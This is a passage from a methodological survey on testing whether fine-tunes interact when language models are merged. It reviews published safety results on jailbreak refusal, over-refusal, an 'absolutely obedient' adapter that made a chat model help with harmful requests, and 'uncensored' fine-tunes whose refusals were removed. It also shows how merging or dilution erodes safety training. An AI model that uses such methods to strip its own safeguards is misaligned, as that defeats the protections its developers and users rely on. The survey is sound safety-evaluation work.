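Merging makes it easy to overcount replicates. Three copies of A and three of B can produce nine merges with no further training, but each copy appears in three of them. If one copy of A is unusually strong, it affects all three of its merges, so the nine contrasts contain much less information than nine separately trained pairs would. If every fine-tune starts from the same base, even many seeds support conclusions only about that base.

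### Fitting a model with an interaction term

A logistic regression can analyze all the responses together:

log-odds of a harmful response = β0 + βA·A + βB·B + βAB·A·B + prompt effect + seed effects

A equals 1 if the model contains fine-tune A and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for B. The prompt effect accounts for some requests being harder than others, and each retrained copy of A or B gets its own seed effect. With several responses per prompt, the regression should also let the effects of A, B and their combination vary between prompts, because otherwise it can understate the error in βAB.

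The interaction is βAB, which is zero when the fine-tunes' effects add in log-odds. In the earlier merge, the base scored 40%, A 20%, B 10% and the merge 8%. If each model answered a different set of 400 prompts, and we leave out prompt and seed effects, exp(βAB) is 2.1, so the merge's odds of a harmful response are 2.1 times what the log-odds rule predicts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.7, which excludes 1, so the antagonism is significant under that rule. Replacing the log-odds on the left side of the regression with the logarithm of the probability gives a test of Bliss.

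### Testing the Bliss prediction

Bliss predicts 5% for this merge, and the observed 8% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If we treat the 5% as exact, the observed value is 2.2 standard errors above it, and the merge looks significantly antagonistic (p ≈ 0.03). But the prediction is calculated from three noisy scores, so it has its own standard error of about 0.95 points. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error of the 3-point difference to 1.7, and the result is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.07).

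Demidenko and Miller (2019), in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*, give a test that counts the variation in all four groups. Writing L for the average logarithm of the scores in a group, it calculates

T = [L(A) + L(B) − L(AB) − L(0)] / [s × √(1/n(A) + 1/n(B) + 1/n(AB) + 1/n(0))]

where s is the standard deviation within groups and each n is a number of replicates. T follows a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the total number of replicates minus 4. For attack success rates, a positive T indicates synergy.

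A large apparent interaction may not be statistically significant. Demidenko and Miller applied the test to data on two drugs in breast-cancer cells, with three replicates per group. The Bliss model predicted 65% more surviving cells than the experiment found, which looks like strong synergy, but the p-value was 0.129.

The formula needs adapting for merges because it assumes independent groups with equal variances. A merge shares its fine-tunes with the single-component models, and the base has no fine-tuning seed. A simple alternative is to retrain A and B several times, calculate the top line of the formula for each new pair, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. Demidenko and Miller use a similar paired test for experiments that match doses. The test on retrained pairs still treats the prompts as fixed.

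### Resampling prompts and seeds

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. Sellam and colleagues resample seeds and test examples together, and their method extends naturally to merges:

1. Draw a new set of prompts from the original set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep the four models' responses to each prompt together, along with any rewordings of the same request.
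2. Draw new sets of trained pairs in the same way. If the study merged every copy of A with every copy of B, draw the copies of A and the copies of B separately.
3. Recalculate the four scores, the no-interaction prediction and the difference between the merge and the prediction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times (Kaplan used 10,000 resamples of questions). The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

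The third step recalculates the prediction for each resample, so the interval includes the prediction's uncertainty. The method works for any of the no-interaction rules, but it needs more than a couple of seeds. With two seeds, half of the resamples contain the same seed twice, and the bootstrap captures on average only half of the variance due to seeds.

When merges cover a grid of coefficients, a fitted surface can combine evidence from neighboring merges. Cremaschi and colleagues model the response to two drugs as the Bliss prediction plus a flexible interaction surface. The prediction is built from an S-shaped curve for each drug, and the interaction is zero wherever either dose is zero. Fitting both at once gives a range of plausible values for each at every pair of doses. Makariadou and colleagues instead fit the single-drug curves first, then use a bootstrap to carry the uncertainty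 in those curves into an interval for each combination. They recommend at least four replicates.

Researchers can reduce a grid to one number by measuring the volume between the observed and predicted surfaces. Lederer and colleagues found that this volume sorted known drug pairs better than fitting a single synergy parameter. A grid made from one A and one B counts as only one trained pair, no matter how many coefficients it covers.

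### Showing that an interaction is absent

A nonsignificant interaction doesn't show that effects add, because a small study can miss a real interaction. Demidenko and Miller make this mistake when they propose, for one of their models, to conclude that drugs are independent whenever the test fails to reject independence. Under that rule, running fewer replicates makes a laboratory more likely to call interacting drugs independent.

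*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the standard solution, an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin m, the largest interaction they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an interaction of −m or below and the other to rule out +m or above. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between −m and +m.

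Suppose the margin is 5 points, and three studies report these contrasts:

| Contrast | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | −2.3 to 4.3 | Additive within 5 points |
| 1 point | 4 points | −5.6 to 7.6 | Undecided |
| 2.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.2 to 3.8 | A real interaction, but smaller than the margin |

Only the first contrast supports the description "no interaction", although a paper might also apply it to the second, since neither is significant. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' performance on Korean and English puzzles, found the third combination in four models, whose differences were significant but all well within its 10-point margin.

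If the true contrast is zero, showing equivalence with 80% power requires a standard error of about a third of the margin, or 1.7 points here. With the variances used for the table of prompts, that takes nearly 1,400 shared prompts.

Researchers choose the margin by judging how large a difference would matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagreed by more than that. For safety, the margin should reflect how many extra harmful responses would change the decision to release a model. A margin of 5 points is too wide if the merged model is meant to have an attack success rate of 2%. Researchers also need to set the margin before they see the results, because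 a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to contain almost any interval. Kaplan reports equivalence ranges beside a 5-point reference value, but acknowledges not having fixed that value before the measurements.

### Testing many merges at once

Five fine-tunes make ten pairs. Testing each pair on attack success, over-refusal and capability takes 30 tests. If there are no interactions and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 79%. Testing each pair at 16 combinations of coefficients raises the number of tests to 480, of which about 24 would be significant by chance.

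The simplest protection against false positives is to name one measure, one pair and one set of coefficients as the main test. When several tests matter equally, Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive among them. With 30 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next smallest with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This correction lowers power. With a standard error of 4 points, an interaction would have to be about 16 points, instead of 11 without the correction, to pass the first comparison 80% of the time.

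Makariadou and colleagues consider this kind of control too conservative for dose grids. They instead limit the expected share of intervals that both miss the true effect and lead to the wrong conclusion about whether it is synergistic, antagonistic or absent. Their approach suits a search for promising merges, where a few mistakes are tolerable, but a claim that one specific merge is safe needs the stricter control.

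### The best merge in a search

Researchers often try many merges and report the one that scored best. Suppose they test 20 pairs with no interaction, and each contrast has an independent standard error of 4 points. The best pair will appear to have about 7.5 points of synergy on average. If they calculate its p-value as if they had tested only that pair, they fail to account for having picked the best of 20.

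The remedy is to choose with one set of data and measure with another, as when selecting prompts. Chang and colleagues used half of a model's responses to pick the prompts that most often broke it, and calculated its score from the other half. The final test of a merge needs new prompts, because the search may have favored coefficients that happen to suit the old ones, and new responses to those prompts wouldn't correct for that. If the claim is about a training recipe, the test also needs new seeds.

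Kaplan's work shows how an effect can shrink on retesting. After a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan chose two that had changed clearly and wrote new questions for them. A measure of self-interested behavior dropped by about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 on the new questions. The interval for the preliminary estimate ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible, but choosing behaviors that had changed clearly would itself produce some shrinkage.

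Searching over coefficients can also bias the comparison between a merge and the fine-tunes it combines. If researchers try 16 combinations of coefficients for the merge but test each fine-tune only at full strength, the merge has 16 chances to get a lucky score and each fine-tune has one. To claim that the best merge beats the best single fine-tune, researchers should search over the single fine-tunes' coefficients too, then compare the best of each on new prompts.

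## What do merges of two protective fine-tunes show?

None of the published merges described here includes every model that an interaction contrast needs, at clearly matching coefficients. Their scores still narrow down what could have happened, and in some cases one or two extra evaluations would settle the matter. (Calculations on published scores are not in the papers unless the text says so.)

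### Harm grading merged with jailbreak refusal

Choudhary and colleagues used the same settings to fine-tune two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model with one billion weights. One copy learned from CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 3. The other learned from WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples, to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two copies with four methods, giving each copy equal weight every time.

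| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

If each fine-tune's effect grew in a straight line with its coefficient and the effects added, the linear average would score the mean of its two parents. It doesn't come close on grading or refusal:

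| Measure | Parents' mean | Linear average | Difference | Possible interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading accuracy | 38.9% | 12.7% | −26.2 points | −64.8 to +12.4 points |
| Jailbreaks refused | 44.4% | 81.1% | +36.7 points | −6.9 to +80.3 points |
| Harmless prompts answered | 86.9% | 81.0% | −5.9 points | −19.0 to +7.2 points |

In the merged model, the differences look like antagonism in grading and synergy in refusal. But each difference combines any interaction with the effect of dilution, and nobody evaluated either fine-tune alone at half strength. If the grading fine-tune scores about 12% alone at half strength, there is no interaction in grading. That would be a steep drop from full strength, but the effect of the misaligned adapter that Zhou and Rodolà diluted fell even more steeply. The refusal result could also be additive, for instance if, at half strength, the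 grading fine-tune leaves refusal at 25% and the refusal fine-tune raises it to about 85%.

The last column of the table shows how much the missing scores matter, assuming only that a half-strength fine-tune scores between the base and the full-strength version. For refusal, this puts the half-strength grading fine-tune between 0.8% and 28.7% and the half-strength refusal fine-tune between 28.7% and 88.0%. Subtracting the sum of the two lowest scores, and then the sum of the two highest, from 81.1 + 28.7 gives the two ends of the range. If the assumption holds, the data rule out strong antagonism in refusal and strong synergy in grading. They don't rule out additivity for any of the three measures.

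The scores are also hard to interpret. The grading fine-tune refuses only 0.8% of jailbreaks, but Choudhary and colleagues trained it to respond with a grade rather than a refusal. It may have written very few harmful answers, but we can't tell because they report no attack success rate.

Grading accuracy has the opposite problem. Random guessing among four grades would be right 25% of the time, so the base model's 0.3% suggests that it hardly ever gives a recognizable grade. The linear average is also below chance. It may still have some ability to tell mild harm from severe harm but often fail to respond with a grade. If it refuses a prompt instead of grading it, the refusal replaces the grade, so some loss of grading is unavoidable however well the network combines the two behaviors. Reporting how often each model gives any grade, and how accurate those grades are, would show whether the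 merged model lost the ability to grade or just gives fewer grades.

The linear average looks like a milder version of the refusal fine-tune. Its refusal rate on jailbreaks is 6.9 points lower, and its answer rate on harmless prompts is 7.2 points higher. Applying half of the refusal fine-tune's weight changes, without merging in the other fine-tune, might give the same tradeoff.

### Did the larger task vector overwrite the smaller one?

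Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference in size between the two task vectors. The vectors hardly oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector is four to five times as long in every layer (0.84 to 1.41, against 0.20 to 0.35), partly because the refusal fine-tune had about 29 times as many training examples.

Size clearly matters for TIES and DARE-TIES, where the fine-tune with the larger change tends to determine the sign when the two conflict. The refusal fine-tune determined the sign in 73.5% of these conflicts. The argument that size matters is weaker for plain averaging, because the average contains exactly half of the grading task vector regardless of the other vector's length. A longer second vector could still have a larger side effect or a larger interaction with the grading vector.

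To separate size from the amount of data, they retrained the refusal fine-tune on 9,000 examples, about as many as the grading fine-tune had, and repeated the merges:

| Model, matched data | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear average and SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
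| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

The number of large weight changes in the refusal fine-tune fell about fortyfold. If the size of that fine-tune had destroyed grading, grading should have recovered, but under linear averaging it fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. Dilution, the halving of the grading fine-tune in the average, explains this better. Neither version of the refusal fine-tune alone changes grading by more than half a point, so if the effects add, both averages should score about the same as half of the grading fine-tune by itself. An interaction that doesn't depend on the refusal fine-tune's size could produce the same pattern, and merging the grading fine-tune with a random vector would help test for one.

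Grading recovered only with DARE-TIES, to 20.0%, while refusal dropped almost to the base model's level. That fits the size explanation, although DARE deletes weight changes at random and the paper gives only one score for this merge. Choudhary and colleagues treat the matched run as causal support for the size explanation, but caution that the retrained fine-tune was also weaker at refusing. They leave merging with equalized lengths but no retraining for future work.

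The refusal scores also fit a dose-response account. Averaging lowered the large refusal fine-tune's score by only 7 points (88.0% to 81.1%), but it lowered the small one's by 18 (77.0% to 58.8%). Long training may push a model so far along the dose-response curve that half of the change still produces nearly the full effect. The small fine-tune would not be as far along, so halving its change would reduce refusal more.

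They also searched for the attention heads each model needs, which are the components that move information between positions in a text. The grading fine-tune needed 76 of 104 and the refusal fine-tune 63, with 46 in common. After linear averaging, the merged model still needed 14 of the 17 heads specific to the refusal fine-tune, but just 13 of the 30 specific to the grading fine-tune. With matched data, that imbalance largely disappeared but grading stayed just as poor, so the number of surviving heads doesn't explain the score. The search also found only one workable set of heads per model, and other sets might work equally well.

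Choudhary and colleagues describe their work as a case study of one small model and one pair of objectives, with no test of general ability and only one set of merge weights. SLERP produced almost the same weights as linear averaging, and the scores differed by at most half a point, so noise in the testing probably doesn't explain the large gaps. The study didn't measure differences between training runs. The most useful addition would be the two half-strength models, which need no training.

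### A safety adapter merged with an obedient one

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) merged two adapters for Llama-2-7B-chat in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, but only one of them is protective. They trained the other on 30 instructions that cast the model as an "absolutely obedient" agent, which made it willing to help with harmful requests. They trained the safety adapter on a similarly small set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. They combined the adapters' complete weight changes, with coefficients that always summed to 1, and used GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5.

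| Obedience adapter | Safety adapter | Responses rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 44.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 40.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 32.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0% |

Gudipudi and colleagues attribute the 42-point drop to the fusion. But the obedience adapter lost 40% of its strength as the safety adapter's share rose, and that alone could have restored the chat model's original refusals. The published scores don't include the obedience adapter alone at 0.6 strength.

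We could learn a lot from that one score. Llama-2-7B-chat already had safety training, so it may give almost no responses rated 5, with or without the safety adapter. If so, the interaction contrast in the last row is about 2 minus the obedience adapter's score alone at 0.6. A score of 2% would mean that the safety adapter contributed nothing, while a score of 40% would give a contrast of −38 points, all of it protective.

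Even −38 points would need careful wording, because a safety adapter has almost no harmful responses to prevent on a base model that already refuses nearly everything. Its protection can appear only when something else makes the model harmful. Under simple addition, all of that protection would count as interaction. A fairer test would compare the share of the obedient model's harmful responses that the safety adapter blocks with the share it blocks on some other model that complies often.

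The fall from 32.9% to 2.0% was sudden, since each coefficient moved by only 0.1. Testing each adapter alone at several strengths between those points would show which one's effect changes so sharply. At a safety weight of 0.4, the merged model also tended to refuse harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.3 the more balanced setting. They had only 50 such prompts, so these over-refusal scores could have standard errors of up to 7 points.

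### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In a larger study, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude that two kinds of protective training, for honesty and for harmlessness, "weaken each other". They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on preference data, which pairs better responses with worse ones. They made separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, plus one for helpfulness and honesty together and one for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

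Their harmlessness score averages two tests: SaladBench, which measures safety, and OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal and gives higher scores to models that refuse fewer harmless requests. Separating the two changes the picture. These are the changes, in points, from each starting model:

| Model and training | Helpfulness | Honesty | SaladBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, helpfulness | +0.9 | +1.5 | −1.3 | +15.1 |
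| Llama-3, honesty | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3, harmlessness | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Mistral, helpfulness | +0.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 | +6.0 |
| Mistral, honesty | −1.1 | +3.0 | +5.9 | −13.9 |
| Mistral, harmlessness | +0.2 | −3.2 | +7.4 | −5.1 |

Honesty training improved the safety score on both models. The whole decline in "harmlessness" comes from OR-Bench, so it reflects more refusals rather than more harmful answers. Harmlessness training lowered honesty by 3.2 points on Mistral but by only 0.2 on Llama-3, and the Llama-3 drop is too small to call a conflict without error bars.

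More importantly, every row in the table describes a model with one fine-tune, so "weaken each other" refers to the side effects of two separate fine-tunes. A merge of the honesty and harmlessness fine-tunes could score exactly as these side effects predict, or better or worse. Yang and colleagues never merged that pair by itself.

Instead, in their main experiment, they merged all five fine-tunes at once, using 12 existing methods, and compared the results with three ways of training one model on the combined data. Their overall measure is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model:

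| | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fine-tune | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Mixed data, three methods | 3.9% to 10.2% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Merging, 12 existing methods | 0.5% to 13.0% | −0.3% to 2.5% |
| Their new merging method, RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues describe merging as better than mixing data, but this holds mostly for the best merging methods. On each model, only three of the twelve existing methods beat the best data mixture. Only TSVM, which makes the main directions of the different fine-tunes perpendicular before adding them, did so on both models. On Llama-3, eight of the twelve merges scored lower than one of their component models, the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

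The overall measure is also misleading about safety. For the TSVM merge on Llama-3, OR-Bench rose from 27.0 to 67.8 while SaladBench fell from 91.2 to 89.4. Harmlessness accounts for about 11 of the 13 percentage points of overall improvement, and that part comes entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. This helps users, since the original Llama-3 scored badly on OR-Bench, but it isn't evidence that merging made protective behaviors reinforce one another.

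### Why five fine-tunes and their merge are not a factorial design

Of the 32 possible combinations of five fine-tunes, Yang and colleagues tested eight: the starting model, the five single fine-tunes, the merge of all five and, in a separate experiment, a merge of the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness models. They did not test any of the ten pairs, the other nine triples or the five sets of four. Each single fine-tune has a coefficient of 1, while an equal average of all five gives each a coefficient of one fifth, so comparing the full merge with the single fine-tunes also reflects the smaller weight on each one.

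The labels also overlap. Three of the five fine-tunes target helpfulness, two target honesty and two target harmlessness. Even a complete set of 32 models would measure interactions between these particular fine-tunes, and deriving an interaction between honesty and harmlessness from those results would take further work. A four-model comparison of the honesty and harmlessness fine-tunes alone would be simpler.

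The published scores do allow one rough check. Assuming that the method called Weight Average gave the five fine-tunes equal shares, its merges should match the mean of the five parents if all the curves are straight and all the effects add:

| Measure | Llama-3, parents' mean | Llama-3, average | Mistral, parents' mean | Mistral, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 59.3 | 59.6 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
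| Honesty | 54.7 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Harmlessness | 64.6 | 66.6 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

None of the merged scores here collapses the way harm grading did. Five of the six are within 2 points of the parents' mean. The exception is honesty on Llama-3, where the averaged model scored 57.8 and its best parent scored 56.0. That gain might be synergy or luck, because with 500 test questions, for example, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Where the scores are close to the mean, dilution and interaction could be offsetting each other.

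The two studies' results may differ because preference training only adjusted how these chat models already behaved, whereas Gemma started with almost no ability to grade harm. When a score starts near zero and depends on giving a response in a particular form, the gain from fine-tuning could easily vanish at half strength. Scaling down the single fine-tunes in both studies would test this.

Yang and colleagues nearly provide a complete four-model comparison, but for two refinements to their merging method instead of two behaviors. TSVM, which has neither refinement, improved Llama-3 by 13.0%. Adding one gave 13.6%, adding the other gave 13.7%, and adding both gave 15.0%. The interaction contrast is about +0.7 percentage points, which could be noise because there are no error bars. The same four-model design would have answered the question about honesty and harmlessness.

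### Merging personality traits

*Persona Cartography* (2026) makes the most explicit claim that behaviors add. It describes adapters that strengthen or suppress each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Across six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the adapters combined "approximately additively", and applying them at moderate strength preserved performance on tests of ability.

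One example combined two adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one that suppresses conscientiousness and one that strengthens extraversion. Conscientiousness was close to its level with the first adapter alone, and extraversion was close to its level with the second alone. The other three traits were harder to predict.

This is good evidence that one adapter doesn't erase the other. It is a less direct test of additivity, because the prediction for conscientiousness should also include the extraversion adapter's side effect on that trait. Unless that side effect is near zero, a merge that exactly matches the conscientiousness adapter alone has departed from additivity.

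The researchers then tested safety with WildJailbreak prompts on the same Llama model. Strengthening agreeableness made the model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Strengthening conscientiousness changed both rates only slightly. Merging the two rescaled adapters reduced harmful compliance with little over-refusal, a balance no single adapter achieved.

That result is useful, and it would also show a striking interaction if the scales matched. Suppose over-refusal is 5% on the base, 20% with agreeableness, 5% with conscientiousness and 7% with both (invented numbers). Simple addition predicts 20% for the merge, so the contrast is −13 points. Conscientiousness would be cancelling most of the over-refusal that agreeableness adds, despite having no effect on over-refusal alone.

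The rescaling allows a more mundane explanation. If agreeableness was weaker in the merge than in the single-adapter test, that weaker version may cause less over-refusal on its own. If its over-refusal rate alone were 8%, the contrast would shrink to −1 point. A weaker agreeableness adapter without conscientiousness might therefore offer nearly the same balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal as the merge.

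The researchers also trained a control adapter with the same procedure but instructed it not to vary on any of the five traits. When a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, this adapter still changed how often the model apologized, almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. The training procedure evidently teaches something besides the intended trait.

Any two adapters from this procedure may therefore share a component, which could make them appear to interact. Merging the agreeableness adapter with the control adapter would test this. If over-refusal falls as much as it does in the merge with the conscientiousness adapter, conscientiousness isn't the reason for the drop.

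We also can't tell from a trait's name whether changing it will make a model more or less safe. In *Persona Cartography*, suppressing agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B more compliant with harmful requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on low-agreeableness conversations reduced jailbreaks on all four models tested, with an especially large reduction on a Llama-3.1-8B model. The two studies used different training data, and "agreeableness" can include trust and compliance as well as concern for others.

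An unsigned project from September 2026 tested additivity more directly, using ten mixtures of personality directions on Qwen3.5-4B. *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* reports that the measured effects differed from the additive prediction by a median of 53% of the predicted effect, about 2.5 times the judge's noise. However, the project shrank each mixture to the length of a single direction. If the prediction used full-strength effects, that shrinking alone would produce a difference of about 29% in a perfectly additive mixture of two directions, and the write-up doesn't state whether the prediction allowed for this. The source is a wiki that Claude compiled from the project's files (persona-curvature wiki, 2026).

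### Which conclusions the measured models allow

| Study | Cells measured | Cells missing or unmatched | Verdict allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Base, two full-strength fine-tunes, equal-weight merges | Each fine-tune alone at half strength | Refusal mostly survives merging and harm grading doesn't; additivity, antagonism in grading and synergy in refusal all remain possible |
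| Gudipudi and colleagues | Obedience adapter at full strength, four mixtures with a safety adapter | Harmfulness of the base; each adapter alone at its strength in the mixture | One mixture is far less harmful than the obedience adapter; dilution could be the whole cause |
| Yang and colleagues | Base, five full-strength fine-tunes, merges of all five, a merge of one triple | All pairs, nine of the ten triples and all sets of four; single fine-tunes at the merge's coefficients | Each kind of training has side effects; the best merges beat mixed data on the overall measure; no verdict on any pair |
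| *Persona Cartography* | Base, single trait adapters, combinations, a control adapter | Single adapters matched to the rescaled safety pair; a trait adapter merged with the control | Trait effects combine roughly additively; the agreeableness and conscientiousness pair is useful, but its interaction is unproven |
| *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* | Base, single directions, ten mixtures | A prediction clearly scaled to each mixture's strength | A provisional sign that some trait effects don't add, of uncertain size |

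## What happens to safety when it is merged with an unrelated skill?

Most developers who merge models want to add a skill, such as mathematics or medicine, and hope the model stays as safe as it was. Hammoud and colleagues drew attention to the risk that it won't in a 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. According to Ma and colleagues, the paper showed that simply merging skill models into a safety-trained model makes it less safe. Hammoud and colleagues used a classifier to label responses to fixed prompts. As a remedy, they generated extra safety examples and re-tuned each merge with them.

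The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", blames one component for the damage. A skill model that complies with harmful requests on its own can lower a merge's safety through its side effect, and averaging can lower it further by diluting the safety training. Neither requires the skill and the safety training to interact. (As before, calculations on published scores are not in the papers unless the text says so.)

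### Adding alignment to a medical or financial model

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) use their method, MergeAlign, to add two task vectors at full strength to a pretrained Llama-3-8B with no safety training. One vector comes from further training on medical or financial text. The other comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the official chat version, so it contains general instruction training as well as safety training.

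They scored the base, each component alone and the merge on the same two safety tests, which gives all four models at matching coefficients. These are the shares of unsafe responses:

| Test and domain | Base | Alignment alone | Domain alone | Merge | Bliss prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts, medicine | 77.4% | 1.2% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Red-team prompts, finance | 77.4% | 1.2% | 47.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
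| BeaverTails, medicine | 29.1% | 0.7% | 32.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| BeaverTails, finance | 29.1% | 0.7% | 20.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The merges are about as safe as the chat model, which is what a developer would want to know, but the scores are much weaker evidence about interaction. By Bliss's rule, the same merges are antagonistic on the first test and synergistic on the second. Each merge gave only about 9 to 14 unsafe responses per test, so a few judging errors could change the classification. Simple addition doesn't help, because it predicts that more than 100% of responses will be safe in three of the four rows. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge that their aligned model was nearly perfect and that weaker ones might be more informative.

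Their medical knowledge scores leave more room for an interaction to show. The base averaged 51.6 on five medical tests, the chat model 58.1, the medical model 61.4 and the merge 61.3. The merge scored only 0.1 points below the medical model. But chat training alone added 6.5 points to the base, so adding the two models' gains predicts 67.9 for the merge, and the interaction contrast is −6.5. One possible reason is that both kinds of training teach the base how to answer exam questions, which it needs to learn only once.

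Thakkar and colleagues also tried MergeAlign on specialist Qwen2.5 models. The coding model became safer with little loss of skill, but the merged mathematics model lost both safety and mathematical ability. The researchers suggest that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Another possibility is that mathematics training moved the weights further than coding training did.

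### How much of the loss is dilution?

When Thakkar and colleagues used SLERP instead of adding the vectors, the medical merge responded safely to 92% of the red-team prompts, down from 98%. They suspect interference, but their SLERP recipe gave the chat model full weight in the first and last layers and none in the middle ones. Leaving out that much of the alignment vector could explain the drop without interference.

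Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, show how quickly safety can disappear when nothing else is added. They interpolated between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, which amounts to scaling one task vector up and down. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, they report these safety scores:

| Strength of instruction tuning | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
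|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Removing a tenth of the instruction tuning lowered Gemma's score by 28 points and eliminated Qwen's entire gain. If someone had merged 90% of either model with 10% of a mathematics fine-tune, the same drop would have looked as if the mathematics fine-tune had caused it.

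The sharp drop may partly reflect how the test works. Gemma's score hardly changes between strengths of 0 and 0.5, as would happen if the model gave the same answer to nearly every item. Instruction-following faded much more slowly, from 77% at full strength to 76% at 0.9, so we can't use one behavior's dilution curve to predict another's. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1 to 2.5 points below their base model, although Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than its base. Without error bars, we can't tell whether that difference is real.

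Dilution can also be useful. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use, and the models became more willing to fulfil harmful requests. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with the model it started from:

(1 − λ)θ0 + λ(θ0 + τ) = θ0 + λτ

The method they call merging only shrinks the skill's own task vector. Across three models, with three training seeds for each task, it often brought attack success close to its original level while keeping or improving task performance. The side effect on safety faded faster than the skill did. Anyone who merges a skill with a separate safety fine-tune should therefore check whether using less of the skill would work as well.

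### A mathematics skill on three safety-trained models

Ma and colleagues built the nearest thing to a factorial study of this question, a benchmark called SkillSafe-Bench. They took three chat models and two fine-tunes for each, one trained on mathematics and one "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed its refusals. They applied each fine-tune with four merge methods at five coefficients, for a total of 120 merged models, and tested them all on 400 harmful prompts. Averaged over the four methods, attack success was:

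| Base and fine-tune | Base alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
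| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

Every merge contains only one fine-tune, so the table shows how side effects change with the amount of that fine-tune in the merge, but not how two fine-tunes interact.

The four methods scored within 3.5 points of one another, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the method. But the methods differ little when there is only one task vector, because TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve and a weighted average with the base is algebraically the same as adding the scaled task vector. The scores for those two equivalent methods still differ by up to 2.6 points, which is a rough estimate of the noise in the other comparisons.

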